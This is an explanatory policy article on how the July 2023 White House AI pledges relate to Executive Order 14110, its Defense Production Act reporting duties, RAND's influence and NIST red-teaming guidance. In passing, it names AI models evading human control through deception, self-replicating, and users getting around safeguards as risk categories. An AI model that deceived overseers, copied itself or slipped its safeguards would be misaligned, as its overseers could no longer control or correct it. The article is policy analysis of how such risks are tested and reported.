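# How the 2023 White House AI commitments fed into Executive Order 14110 and NIST guidance

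## The July 2023 pledges and the government's legal tools

On 21 July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their most powerful models, guard them against theft, label AI-generated images and audio, and publish what their models could and could not do. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large models to report to the federal government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on several of the same subjects. The order "built on the voluntary commitments", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

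The parts of Executive Order 14110 that bound companies are better described as loosely related to the July 2023 pledges than as a mandatory version of them. The two texts share many subjects and some phrases, but the order's reporting duties drew their legal force from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial support for national defence. The computing thresholds that decided who had to report also have no counterpart in the July text. Companies had pledged to protect or test their models, and the order required them to tell the government what they had done.

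### What the companies promised

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight pledges, the July commitments, appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In short form, the companies agreed to:

1. Red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
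2. Share information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, through provenance data, a watermark or both.
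6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of significant new models, including their societal risks.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy frontier systems for problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

Several of these terms recur in the later documents. Red-teaming is structured testing that tries to make an AI system fail or do harm so that developers can find its flaws. Model weights are the learned numbers inside a model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model, so stealing a copy of the weights is in effect stealing the model. Provenance data is information attached to content that records where it came from and how it was changed, while a watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself and designed to be hard to remove.

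Some of the pledges are much more specific than others. The first lists the dangers that testers should examine: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; tool use and control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and bias. Under the third, companies were to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. The fifth excludes text and content that is plainly artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. A watermark had to identify the service or model but not the user. An outsider would struggle to say what would count as breaking the seventh or eighth pledge.

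In September 2023 the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed on 26 July 2024, nine months after the order, which brought the total to sixteen. The September group's version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), differs slightly from the July text. It acknowledges that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and it qualifies the testing and information-sharing pledges with references to privacy law and contractual obligations. These additions suit a group that included a chip maker and several sellers of business software.

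Nobody had the job of checking compliance. The pledges called for some outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that they lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* pointed to one indirect route to enforcement, through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. That route depends on consumer protection law and would have existed even if Biden had never signed an order.

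### Which models, and for how long

Under a scope clause at the start of the July text, pledges that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The limit applies to five of the eight pledges: those on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, content labelling and public reports. When the companies signed, these five pledges therefore covered no model on the market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of models.

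The clause includes no measure of "powerful", and the word "current" is ambiguous. If "current" means July 2023, the pledges would cover more and more models as the industry moved past GPT-4. If it means the time of each model's release, they would cover only models more powerful than any others available at that time, and the pledges on these five subjects would not apply to a company in second place. The named examples fit the first reading better, but the wording leaves both possible.

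For the September signatories, the White House changed the standard to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have released several improved versions without triggering the July clause, but under the September clause its next improvement would count. The two groups' pledges therefore differed in reach, although their headings were nearly identical. Neither version uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which became the order's first measure of which models to cover.

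Under the expiry clause, the companies intend the pledges to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is the best evidence in the July text that the people involved expected regulations on the same subjects to replace the pledges. It is weak evidence of how those regulations would be drafted, because a regulation could cover "substantially the same issues" while using none of the pledges' wording and imposing quite different duties. The clause also refers to regulations, and an executive order is not a regulation. Whether anything ever triggered the clause depends on what happened after 2023.

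In its preface to the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The list that the companies adopted describes the pledges more mildly, as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". By September the White House was calling them a "bridge to government action" and confirming that an executive order was in preparation.

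### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Repeating a voluntary promise in an order therefore does not by itself make the promise law. Courts can review whether the president had the power claimed. A later president can generally revoke the order, and Congress can cancel the effect of one that rests on delegated power.

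Biden could instruct the Secretary of Commerce, who works for him, much more freely than he could instruct OpenAI, because he needed a statute to reach a private company. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, reaches companies in several ways. For developers of large models, Biden used the Defense Production Act. For cloud computing providers with foreign customers, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain foreign dealings during a declared emergency. For critical infrastructure, he told the agencies with authority in that field to work towards making safety guidelines mandatory through regulatory or other appropriate action.

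Most of the rest of the order's safety section assigns tasks to government. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*) as applying primarily to the government and the pledges (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023) as applying primarily to the private sector. These labels are coarse, but they point to a difficulty for the theory that the pledges were a template for the order, because much of what companies had promised to do themselves could reappear in the order only as a task for government.

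The order's other weakness was that a later president could revoke it, and President Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025. In a further order (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one.

### The Defense Production Act and the two agencies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts and put them first, and Title III lets the president pay companies to expand production. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a plan to give refineries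 up to $150 million under Title III. Title VII contains the remaining powers, including the power to obtain information from businesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. Biden's reporting requirements depended on this power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, had used this power for decades. Under section 705 of the act, it sends companies compulsory surveys on topics such as production, research and employment to judge whether American industry can support national defence. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects including healthcare products and information technology. A 2025 Federal Register notice estimates 28,000 respondents, with each response taking 8 to 14 hours.

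If someone refuses to answer, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a subpoena under its own regulations, and the government can then ask a federal court to enforce it. A person who wilfully fails to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The bureau treats answers given under section 705 as confidential and normally does not release them, whereas the sixth July commitment called for companies to publish the results of their safety evaluations.

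Congress had granted the power to collect information from companies in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and earlier presidents had delegated it to the Commerce Department. In Executive Order 14110, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use this power within 90 days to require companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" to supply information "on an ongoing basis". The order used that term for a large general-purpose AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The direction and the idea of standing reports about AI training were new, but the legal authority already existed and did not come from the July commitments. Whether section 705 covered reports of this sort as well as industrial surveys came into dispute in 2024.

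Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a recent lapse in October and November 2025. A reporting duty that rests on the DPA can therefore end if a president revokes it or if Congress fails to renew the powers behind it.

NIST writes technical guidance and does not regulate, so companies can ignore its advice without breaking any rule. Its main document in this field, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the July commitments, and the second pledge names it as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt. Biden's order then gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, extend its secure software guidance to AI models, and produce guidelines for red-teaming. The mandatory part of the order drew on this voluntary guidance in one way.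 Developers had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on the NIST guidance, which could therefore affect what they reported.

### Three tests for each pledge

A pledge could be a "template" for the order in several senses, which three tests distinguish. A pledge meets the subject test if its topic reappears in the order, the wording test if its language reappears, and the duty test if the order places the same obligation on the same party.

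Overlap in subject proves little by itself, because almost any government document about AI in 2023 would have covered testing and cybersecurity. Shared wording is stronger evidence, particularly if the phrase is unusual, but two texts could both have drawn on a third source, such as the NIST framework, or on the ordinary vocabulary of computer security. The duty test is the most demanding. If the order compelled companies to do something they had already promised to do, "template for mandatory rules" would be a fair description even if the drafters had rewritten every sentence.

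The order covers the subject of the third pledge, the protection of model weights, but imposes a different duty. The wording overlaps in part, since the companies promised "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" and the order refers to "physical and cybersecurity measures". The pledge committed a company to protecting its unreleased weights, whereas the order required it to tell the government who owned and held the weights and what measures protected them. A company with poor security could have broken the pledge and still complied with this part of the order, provided that it described its security accurately.

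## Who drafted the executive order, July to October 2023

When the White House published the companies' commitments on 21 July 2023, it announced that it was already developing an executive order, which Biden signed 101 days later. Because work on the two texts overlapped, it is harder to tell which shaped the other. Officials could have taken a phrase found in both from the pledges, or they could have asked the companies to promise something already planned for the order.

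Former White House officials have described the order as the next step after the pledges. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attributed the order far more to the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation whose staff sent the White House proposals for it. The officials' account fits the order's general subject matter, but the provisions on computing power and synthetic DNA have no counterpart in the pledges and fit Cruz's account.

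### From the Oval Office to the East Room

*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) begins in March 2023, when Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a laptop into the Oval Office and gave Biden a demonstration.

In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the heads of AI companies to the White House to talk about the need for voluntary commitments. White House staff then worked on the pledges with the companies, which came back with them in July, according to Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Buchanan also traced the promise of public reports on new models to an earlier idea from civil society groups.

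Biden also discussed AI by telephone with Barack Obama in June. According to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze, Biden then asked Obama to consult his team on a policy. Obama kept in touch about the order with Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and with Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his deputy, Bruce Reed. He also helped prepare for the companies' pledges. According to the report, some of the same people dealt with both the pledges and the order that summer, but it gives no date for Obama's advice on the order, so it does not prove that drafting had begun in June.

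Bruce Reed is the strongest link between the commitments and the order. He confirmed in the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025) that he was deputy chief of staff for policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he and Zients took a special interest in AI and worked to persuade companies to sign the pledges. In the order, Biden made whoever held Reed's post chair of the new White House AI Council, which coordinated the agencies' work. He also gave that official responsibility for a task force on hiring AI specialists and, jointly with the national security adviser, for overseeing a separate memorandum on AI and national security.

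Those appointments show who was to carry out the order, not necessarily who wrote it. But Buchanan also worked in the chief of staff's office, which has a more visible connection to both texts than any other part of the White House. The public evidence suggests that Reed's office ran both efforts, but it does not show who wrote particular clauses. Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly "a key partner in the executive order". She later led the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up within NIST after the signing.

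Buchanan recalled Zients and others insisting early on that the White House had to work on AI faster than government usually does. Biden signed the order on 30 October in the East Room, before about 200 people from the AI world.

### Buchanan's two explanations

In the June 2024 interview, Buchanan described the July pledges and then said that the administration "built on that" with the order. He had worked on AI policy in the White House throughout, so he was in a position to know. But he was also an official presenting his own government's record as an orderly progression, and "built on" can mean only that the order came after the pledges.

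Buchanan went on to say that, under the Defense Production Act, companies had to give the government "much more detailed safety testing information", "separate from the voluntary commitments". By his account, the order added reports to the government to the public reports that companies had already promised. He also said that the order held companies to account for "actually doing the safety tests". That goes further than the order's text, which requires companies to report on tests.

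Six months later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Buchanan traced the order to a different source, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued this non-binding white paper before ChatGPT came out. A panellist had just complained that the administration's AI documents read as if different presidencies had produced them, and Buchanan replied that they were "written by the same people" (CSIS transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He described the order as "taking a lot of what's in the vision and making it more concrete", though with a narrower scope.

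The two explanations are compatible because different parts of the order have different histories. The Blueprint dealt with issues such as discrimination and people's right to know when an automated system is making decisions about them. Those concerns recur in the order's sections on civil rights, consumers and the government's own use of AI. The July pledges are a more plausible source for section 4, the safety section, which covers red-teaming, model weights and content labels. Cruz attributed that section largely to RAND.

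### The case for RAND

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the rival account in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024. He wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role in drafting" the order, particularly section 4. He demanded documents and the names of every RAND employee who had worked on the order. The letter was part of a wider attack on what he called the administration's censorship agenda.

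Cruz's main evidence was a December 2023 Politico article. In his summary, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Cruz added that, within days of the signing, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting. By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson replied that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play down its part.

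Both accounts could be accurate, since a recommendation can include draft clauses. If Politico's account is right, RAND contributed directly to the text, but that does not make it the order's author. Neither account establishes how much of RAND's wording survived review by White House staff, agencies and lawyers.

Cruz also argued that RAND had a motive. He pointed to Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, one of the July signatories, and to $16 million RAND received in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, for work on AI risks. In his view, the order would protect established AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later reported that Matheny, while working in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Buchanan from a Georgetown research centre funded almost entirely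 by Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. Matheny had left government almost a year before the meeting with the company chiefs. These connections may help explain why the White House listened to RAND, but they don't show which clauses RAND supplied. The best public evidence of that is a list of proposals that a RAND expert presented to Congress while the order was still being drafted.

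### Six recommendations beside the order

On 19 September 2023, 41 days before the order was signed, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, recommended six federal actions to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He was particularly worried that AI could help a lone attacker start a pandemic, so two of his six proposals concern gene synthesis, the business of making DNA to order. His proposals on computing clusters and on sellers of synthetic DNA call for "know-your-customer" checks, which require sellers to identify their customers, as banks do.

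Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". The table sets each recommendation beside the nearest provision.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order provided | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a huge computation | Owners report the clusters. Commerce proposes rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | Close on reporting, narrower on customers, no duty to secure the clusters |
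| Developers of models trained with more than about 10^26 operations protect them against theft and leaks | Developers above 10^26 operations report what protection they have | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors review those models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | No independent review and no power to hold a model back |
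| A legal safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No general scheme. A health programme collects reports of clinical errors caused by AI | Missing, except in healthcare |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of DNA-making machines check their customers | A federal framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from those that follow it | Close in subject, binding only through research funding |
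| Sellers screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers screening of sequences but sets no length | Close in subject, binding only through research funding |

Cruz was right about five of the six if "captures" means that the order deals with the same subject. The exception is the safe harbour, which Alstott wanted so that companies could disclose faults in their own systems without facing consequences. The order contains no such protection for AI developers. The second July pledge, on sharing information about risks, comes closer to his idea than anything in the order, but it offered no legal protection either.

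The order imposed very few of the duties that Alstott proposed. Only the requirement to report computing clusters appeared in it more or less as he had described.

Cruz's claim fails most clearly on the pre-release review. Alstott compared this review to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Assessors would examine the risks before training began, test the model at regular intervals during training, and review it again before deployment. If a model failed, developers would have to keep working on it until they had dealt with the problem. But under the order, a company that found alarming results met its reporting duty by reporting them, and nothing in the order allowed the Commerce Department to stop the release. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network in 2024 that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop".

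Biden did ask for advice on something resembling Alstott's review. Under section 4.4, the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to report on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned, including requirements for safety evaluations. The Secretary of Energy had to build tools for testing models for similar dangers, but developers did not have to submit their models to those tests. A defender of Cruz's reading could fairly say that the order laid some groundwork for a review system, though it asked for recommendations on oversight without setting up such a system.

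The order turned two of the proposals on Alstott's list into reporting requirements. He wanted developers to secure their models and an outside body to judge the safety tests, but the order instead required developers to describe their security and submit their test results. The July pledge to protect model weights likewise became a duty to report on their protection. The most likely reason is that the administration was relying on a statute that let it collect information from companies, while a power to license or block AI models would probably have needed a new act of Congress. This limited what the binding part of the order could require, regardless of who supplied the first draft.

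### Where RAND's influence is most likely

The RAND list still accounts for four provisions of the order that are missing from the July commitments: reports on computing clusters, checks on cloud customers, gene-synthesis screening and a numerical threshold. All four also appear in Alstott's testimony. The drafters must have drawn at least these provisions from something other than the pledges.

RAND was not necessarily the source in every case. Checks on cloud customers go back to Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden's drafters took their definitions of cloud services and "foreign person" directly from it. On gene synthesis, Executive Order 14110 directed officials to build on existing government guidance. Other people had proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations before Alstott testified. The cluster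 reports are the best remaining candidate for a RAND contribution, because they closely resemble RAND's proposal and the order cites no earlier source for them.

The timing also makes it unclear where the ideas in Alstott's testimony came from. If Politico's account is right, RAND staff may have sent their drafts to the White House before he testified, which would make his testimony a public version of advice already given. He could also have been recommending to Congress ideas that he knew officials were considering. He had recently been an official himself, first at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and then as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, a title Buchanan also held before becoming special adviser. People who had done the same job might well produce similar lists without copying each other. Calling RAND's role "outside influence"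 is therefore slightly misleading, because its staff included former officials writing to their successors.

### What the order credits, and what it does not

The drafters acknowledged many of their sources. In the Federal Register text, Biden names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework among the steps his administration would build on. Section 10 requires the White House budget office to set minimum practices for agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety, including practices "derived from" those two documents. These include consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people when AI is in use, and letting them appeal to a human. The order openly turns voluntary guidance into requirements here, but for federal agencies, not companies.

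Besides calling for a generative AI companion to the NIST framework, the order directed the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. It also directed American diplomats and standards officials to promote the framework's principles abroad.

The order mentions the July commitments once, in section 11, which covers foreign policy. That section directs the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The reporting duties and the instructions on red-teaming and synthetic content do not refer to the commitments.

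This omission may not mean much. The order does not mention RAND either, and lawyers drafting a duty under the Defense Production Act had good reason to cite the statute but no obvious reason to cite corporate promises. However, the drafters did name a non-binding white paper when they drew on it for the agencies' minimum practices, so they could have named the pledges too. The order's one mention of the pledges treats them as a model for more voluntary pledges, to be used alongside the new reporting duties.

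On the day Executive Order 14110 was signed, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions cover nearly all the ground of the eight July commitments, from testing and protection against insider threats to watermarks and research on climate change. It also adds others, including actions on international technical standards and on protecting personal data and intellectual property. Some of the wording is almost identical. Both texts call for public reports on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find flaws. Neither phrase appears in the order. Judging by the wording, the code draws much more directly on the July commitments than the order does.

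## How the testing and security pledges became reporting duties

The closest counterpart to the July commitments on testing and security is section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110, which deals with developers of dual-use foundation models. Its list of dangerous abilities to test for probably came from the July text. But the section only requires developers to provide "information, reports, or records", not to test or secure their models.

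The table sets the section beside the pledges, leaving out those on content labels and on using AI for problems such as climate change.

| July commitments | Section 4.2(a)(i) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team major new models, using inside and outside testers | Report red-team results and any safety measures connected with them | A promise to test became a duty to report, with no mention of outside testers |
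| Give significant attention to five groups of risks | Until NIST guidance exists, report results on four subjects | Chemical, radiological and societal risks are missing |
| Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Report who owns and holds the weights and what protects them | A promise to protect became a duty to report, and released weights count too |
| No pledge | Report current and planned training and what protects it | New |
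| Work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with companies and governments | Report to the federal government | Compulsory towards the government, with nothing on other companies |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and risks | Nothing | Still voluntary |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Nothing | Still voluntary |
| Give priority to research on societal risks | Nothing | Still voluntary |

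The pledge on sharing information comes closest to a reporting duty, because companies had already promised to tell governments something about dangerous capabilities. But the promise was loose. Companies would "work toward" sharing information through a forum and engage with governments "as appropriate", so a company could have kept its word by joining an industry body. Biden's order replaced this with required reports to the federal government on specific subjects.

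### Which models the duty covered

Section 3(k) of the order, in the Federal Register text, defines a dual-use foundation model by five features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting one part of the data from another (the next word in a sentence, for instance) without labels written by people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model weights.
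- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Executive Order 14110 gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using its dangerous abilities. That rule makes sense because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who has the model's weights may be able to remove them.

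The July commitments applied to models based on how powerful they were relative to competitors, whereas section 3(k) of the order used size and danger as its criteria. A model could therefore fall under the order without being the most powerful on the market. The July commitments also covered image generators more powerful than DALL-E 2, but a model that only makes pictures would be unlikely to meet the order's definition.

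The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, thought the definition mostly excellent but objected to the minimum size. He took it to mean 20 billion parameters and thought a model with 13 billion might one day be dangerous enough to be covered. A more basic problem is that the definition depends on what a model can do, and developers learn much of that by testing, which the order didn't require. In practice, interim computing thresholds determined who had to report. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggested that the drafters assumed any model above the thresholds was a dual-use foundation model.

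The wording of the definition comes more from academic and industry research than from the pledges. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper from the same month as the July commitments, lists "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous capability. The order's definition includes "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which the July text does not mention. The first two features in section 3(k) also closely follow an older definition of a foundation model that the white paper quotes.

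The drafters may have combined the two sources in the wording on weapons. The July text warns of systems that "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", and the white paper warns of a non-expert being able to "design and synthesize" weapons. Section 3(k) describes the danger as "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons. People working on AI risk commonly used these phrases, so the overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied from either document. The match on deception is harder to explain by common usage.

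The white paper had 24 listed authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to the paper not every author endorsed every claim. Some of its ideas therefore came from employees of companies that signed the July commitments, but separately from the pledges.

### What companies had to report

In the first required report, companies had to describe "any ongoing or planned activities" to train or produce a dual-use foundation model, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". The July commitments contained no similar requirement. A signatory could have trained its next model in secret without breaking any pledge, as long as it tested the model before a major public release.

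The security measures also had different purposes. The third July pledge was mainly meant to stop theft and leaks of finished weights, while the training report covered the "integrity" of the training process, which would include preventing an intruder from tampering with a model during training. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed registration and reporting requirements to show regulators how companies were developing frontier models. That proposal is a much closer precedent for the training report than any of the eight pledges.

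In the second report, companies had to identify who owned and possessed the weights of any dual-use foundation model and describe the measures protecting them. The July pledge covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it hardly applied to models whose weights a company such as Meta had already published. The order has no such exception, although a report on who possesses the weights would be of limited use when thousands of people have a copy. Biden dealt with that problem separately in section 4.6 by ordering a public consultation on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

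The drafters dropped the most specific parts of the weights pledge, the limits on staff access and the programme for detecting insider threats.

The third report covered red-team results and "any associated measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives". For example, if a test showed that a model could give useful help with a biological weapon, the company would report the result and any retraining or filtering it had done in response. The requirement applied to any "developed" model, whether or not the company planned to release it, whereas the July red-teaming pledge applied only to major public releases.

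### The interim list of tests

The clearest borrowing from the July commitments is a temporary list of subjects for companies' test reports. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting requirements, but NIST had 270 days to write the red-teaming guidance on which the reports were supposed to depend. For about six months, companies would have to report test results without that guidance, so the drafters supplied the list to fill the gap. It repeats four of the five subjects in the White House's July text, in the same sequence.

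| July commitments | Interim list in the order |
|---|---|
| "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors" |
| "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" |
| "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems" | "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" |
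| The capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate" | "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" |
| "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | Nothing |

The matching order is less striking than it looks, even though four subjects can be listed in 24 orders. Lists of this kind usually put biological and cyber risks first, and with those two fixed, the other two would match by chance half the time.

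The choice of subjects is better evidence that the interim list of tests drew on the July commitments. Tool use and self-replication were much less obvious inclusions in 2023 than biological weapons or hacking. Neither is among the white paper's examples or the three examples in the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition names deception, which has no separate entry on the interim list. These differences suggest that the definition and the list came from different sources, with the July commitments the most likely source for the list. The companies and the White House could also have relied on an earlier list of tests, which would explain the match equally well.

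The order's interim list replaced the July text's "capacity to control physical systems" with the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events". The new phrase is broader and resembles the order's definition of AI, which comes from an existing statute and refers to "real or virtual environments". The order omitted the July text's point that cyber capabilities can also help defenders. The interim list also narrowed the first subject from three kinds of weapon to one and specified "non-state actors".

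The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does cover chemical and radiological weapons, along with nuclear weapons, which the July text doesn't mention. A model could therefore have counted as dual-use because of its skill in chemistry without its developer having to report any chemical test results during the interim period. The drafters gave no reason for this, but the narrower wording fits a concern about biological weapons better than it fits the pledges. Section 4.4, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, has "a particular focus on biological weapons", and RAND's Jeff Alstott had been most worried about a lone attacker starting a pandemic.

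A more likely reason for the omission of societal risks is that Biden was relying on the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose main powers a president can use only to promote national defence. As Morrison Foerster explained, the act defines that term broadly enough to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Biological weapons and software exploits fit easily under those headings. It would have been much harder to argue that a chatbot's bias against a group of users was a matter of national defence.

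The order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so NIST was free to cover bias in its guidance. Companies might then have had to report the results of bias tests as well, which would have closed the gap.

### Whether anyone had to run a test

Before NIST published guidance, companies had to supply the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects, so a company that had done no tests had nothing to supply. Morrison Foerster read the clause the same way, telling clients they would have to report on any red-teaming they had carried out. The wording also created a small incentive to test less, since a company that tested more carefully would have more awkward findings to disclose.

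It is less clear whether the order required testing once NIST had published its guidance. Companies would then have to give the government the results of a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" based on that guidance, which could imply that a test had to take place. Covington, another law firm, told clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order "requires red-teaming" as well as reporting.

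The narrower reading is more convincing. The testing language appears in a list of subjects for "information, reports, or records", and Biden told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests, not require them to. The statute also supports this reading. Section 4.2 "most likely" relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the DPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, likewise distinguishes Biden's use of that power from the far more coercive powers in Title I. A power to collect information is a weak basis for ordering a company to run tests it had not planned.

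Buchanan's claim that the order held companies to account for "actually doing the safety tests" is hard to reconcile with other parts of his Washington AI Network interview. He mentioned discussion of new powers to "require more secure AI systems" and added, "We don't have those authorities right now." When the host asked whether companies would have to explain where they got their training material, he said the government could not compel them to disclose that kind of information to the public. These limits help explain why the pledges to protect model weights and publish results became duties to report to the government.

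Buchanan described how reporting might lead to more testing. Officials would base their questions to companies on the forthcoming NIST guidance, and he expected this to change how companies worked. This is plausible, because an executive who knows that the Commerce Department will ask about biological weapons tests has a good reason to arrange some, if only to avoid reporting that the company had done none. His claim is too strong as a description of the order, but it was a reasonable prediction of its effects.

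The July commitments mattered because the order gave the government access to red-teaming results but did not require developers to do the testing. The 15 companies that had signed the commitments by then had already promised to red-team their models. A developer that had not signed could have crossed the order's computing threshold without any promise or legal duty to test.

### How journalists and officials described it

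Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* says the order "codifies voluntary commitments" from July. Strictly, codifying a rule means putting it into statute, which an executive order doesn't do. Even in the looser sense of making a promise binding, the word fits section 4.2 poorly, and the article's headline is more accurate.

Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, made a more defensible version of the claim, writing that companies had promised in July to share information and that the order was "legally binding". This is right about the part of the second pledge that concerned governments, but it leaves out the promises to test models and protect weights, which remained voluntary. An industry executive told Jones that the government could sue companies that failed to comply, but it could have sued them only for failing to report.

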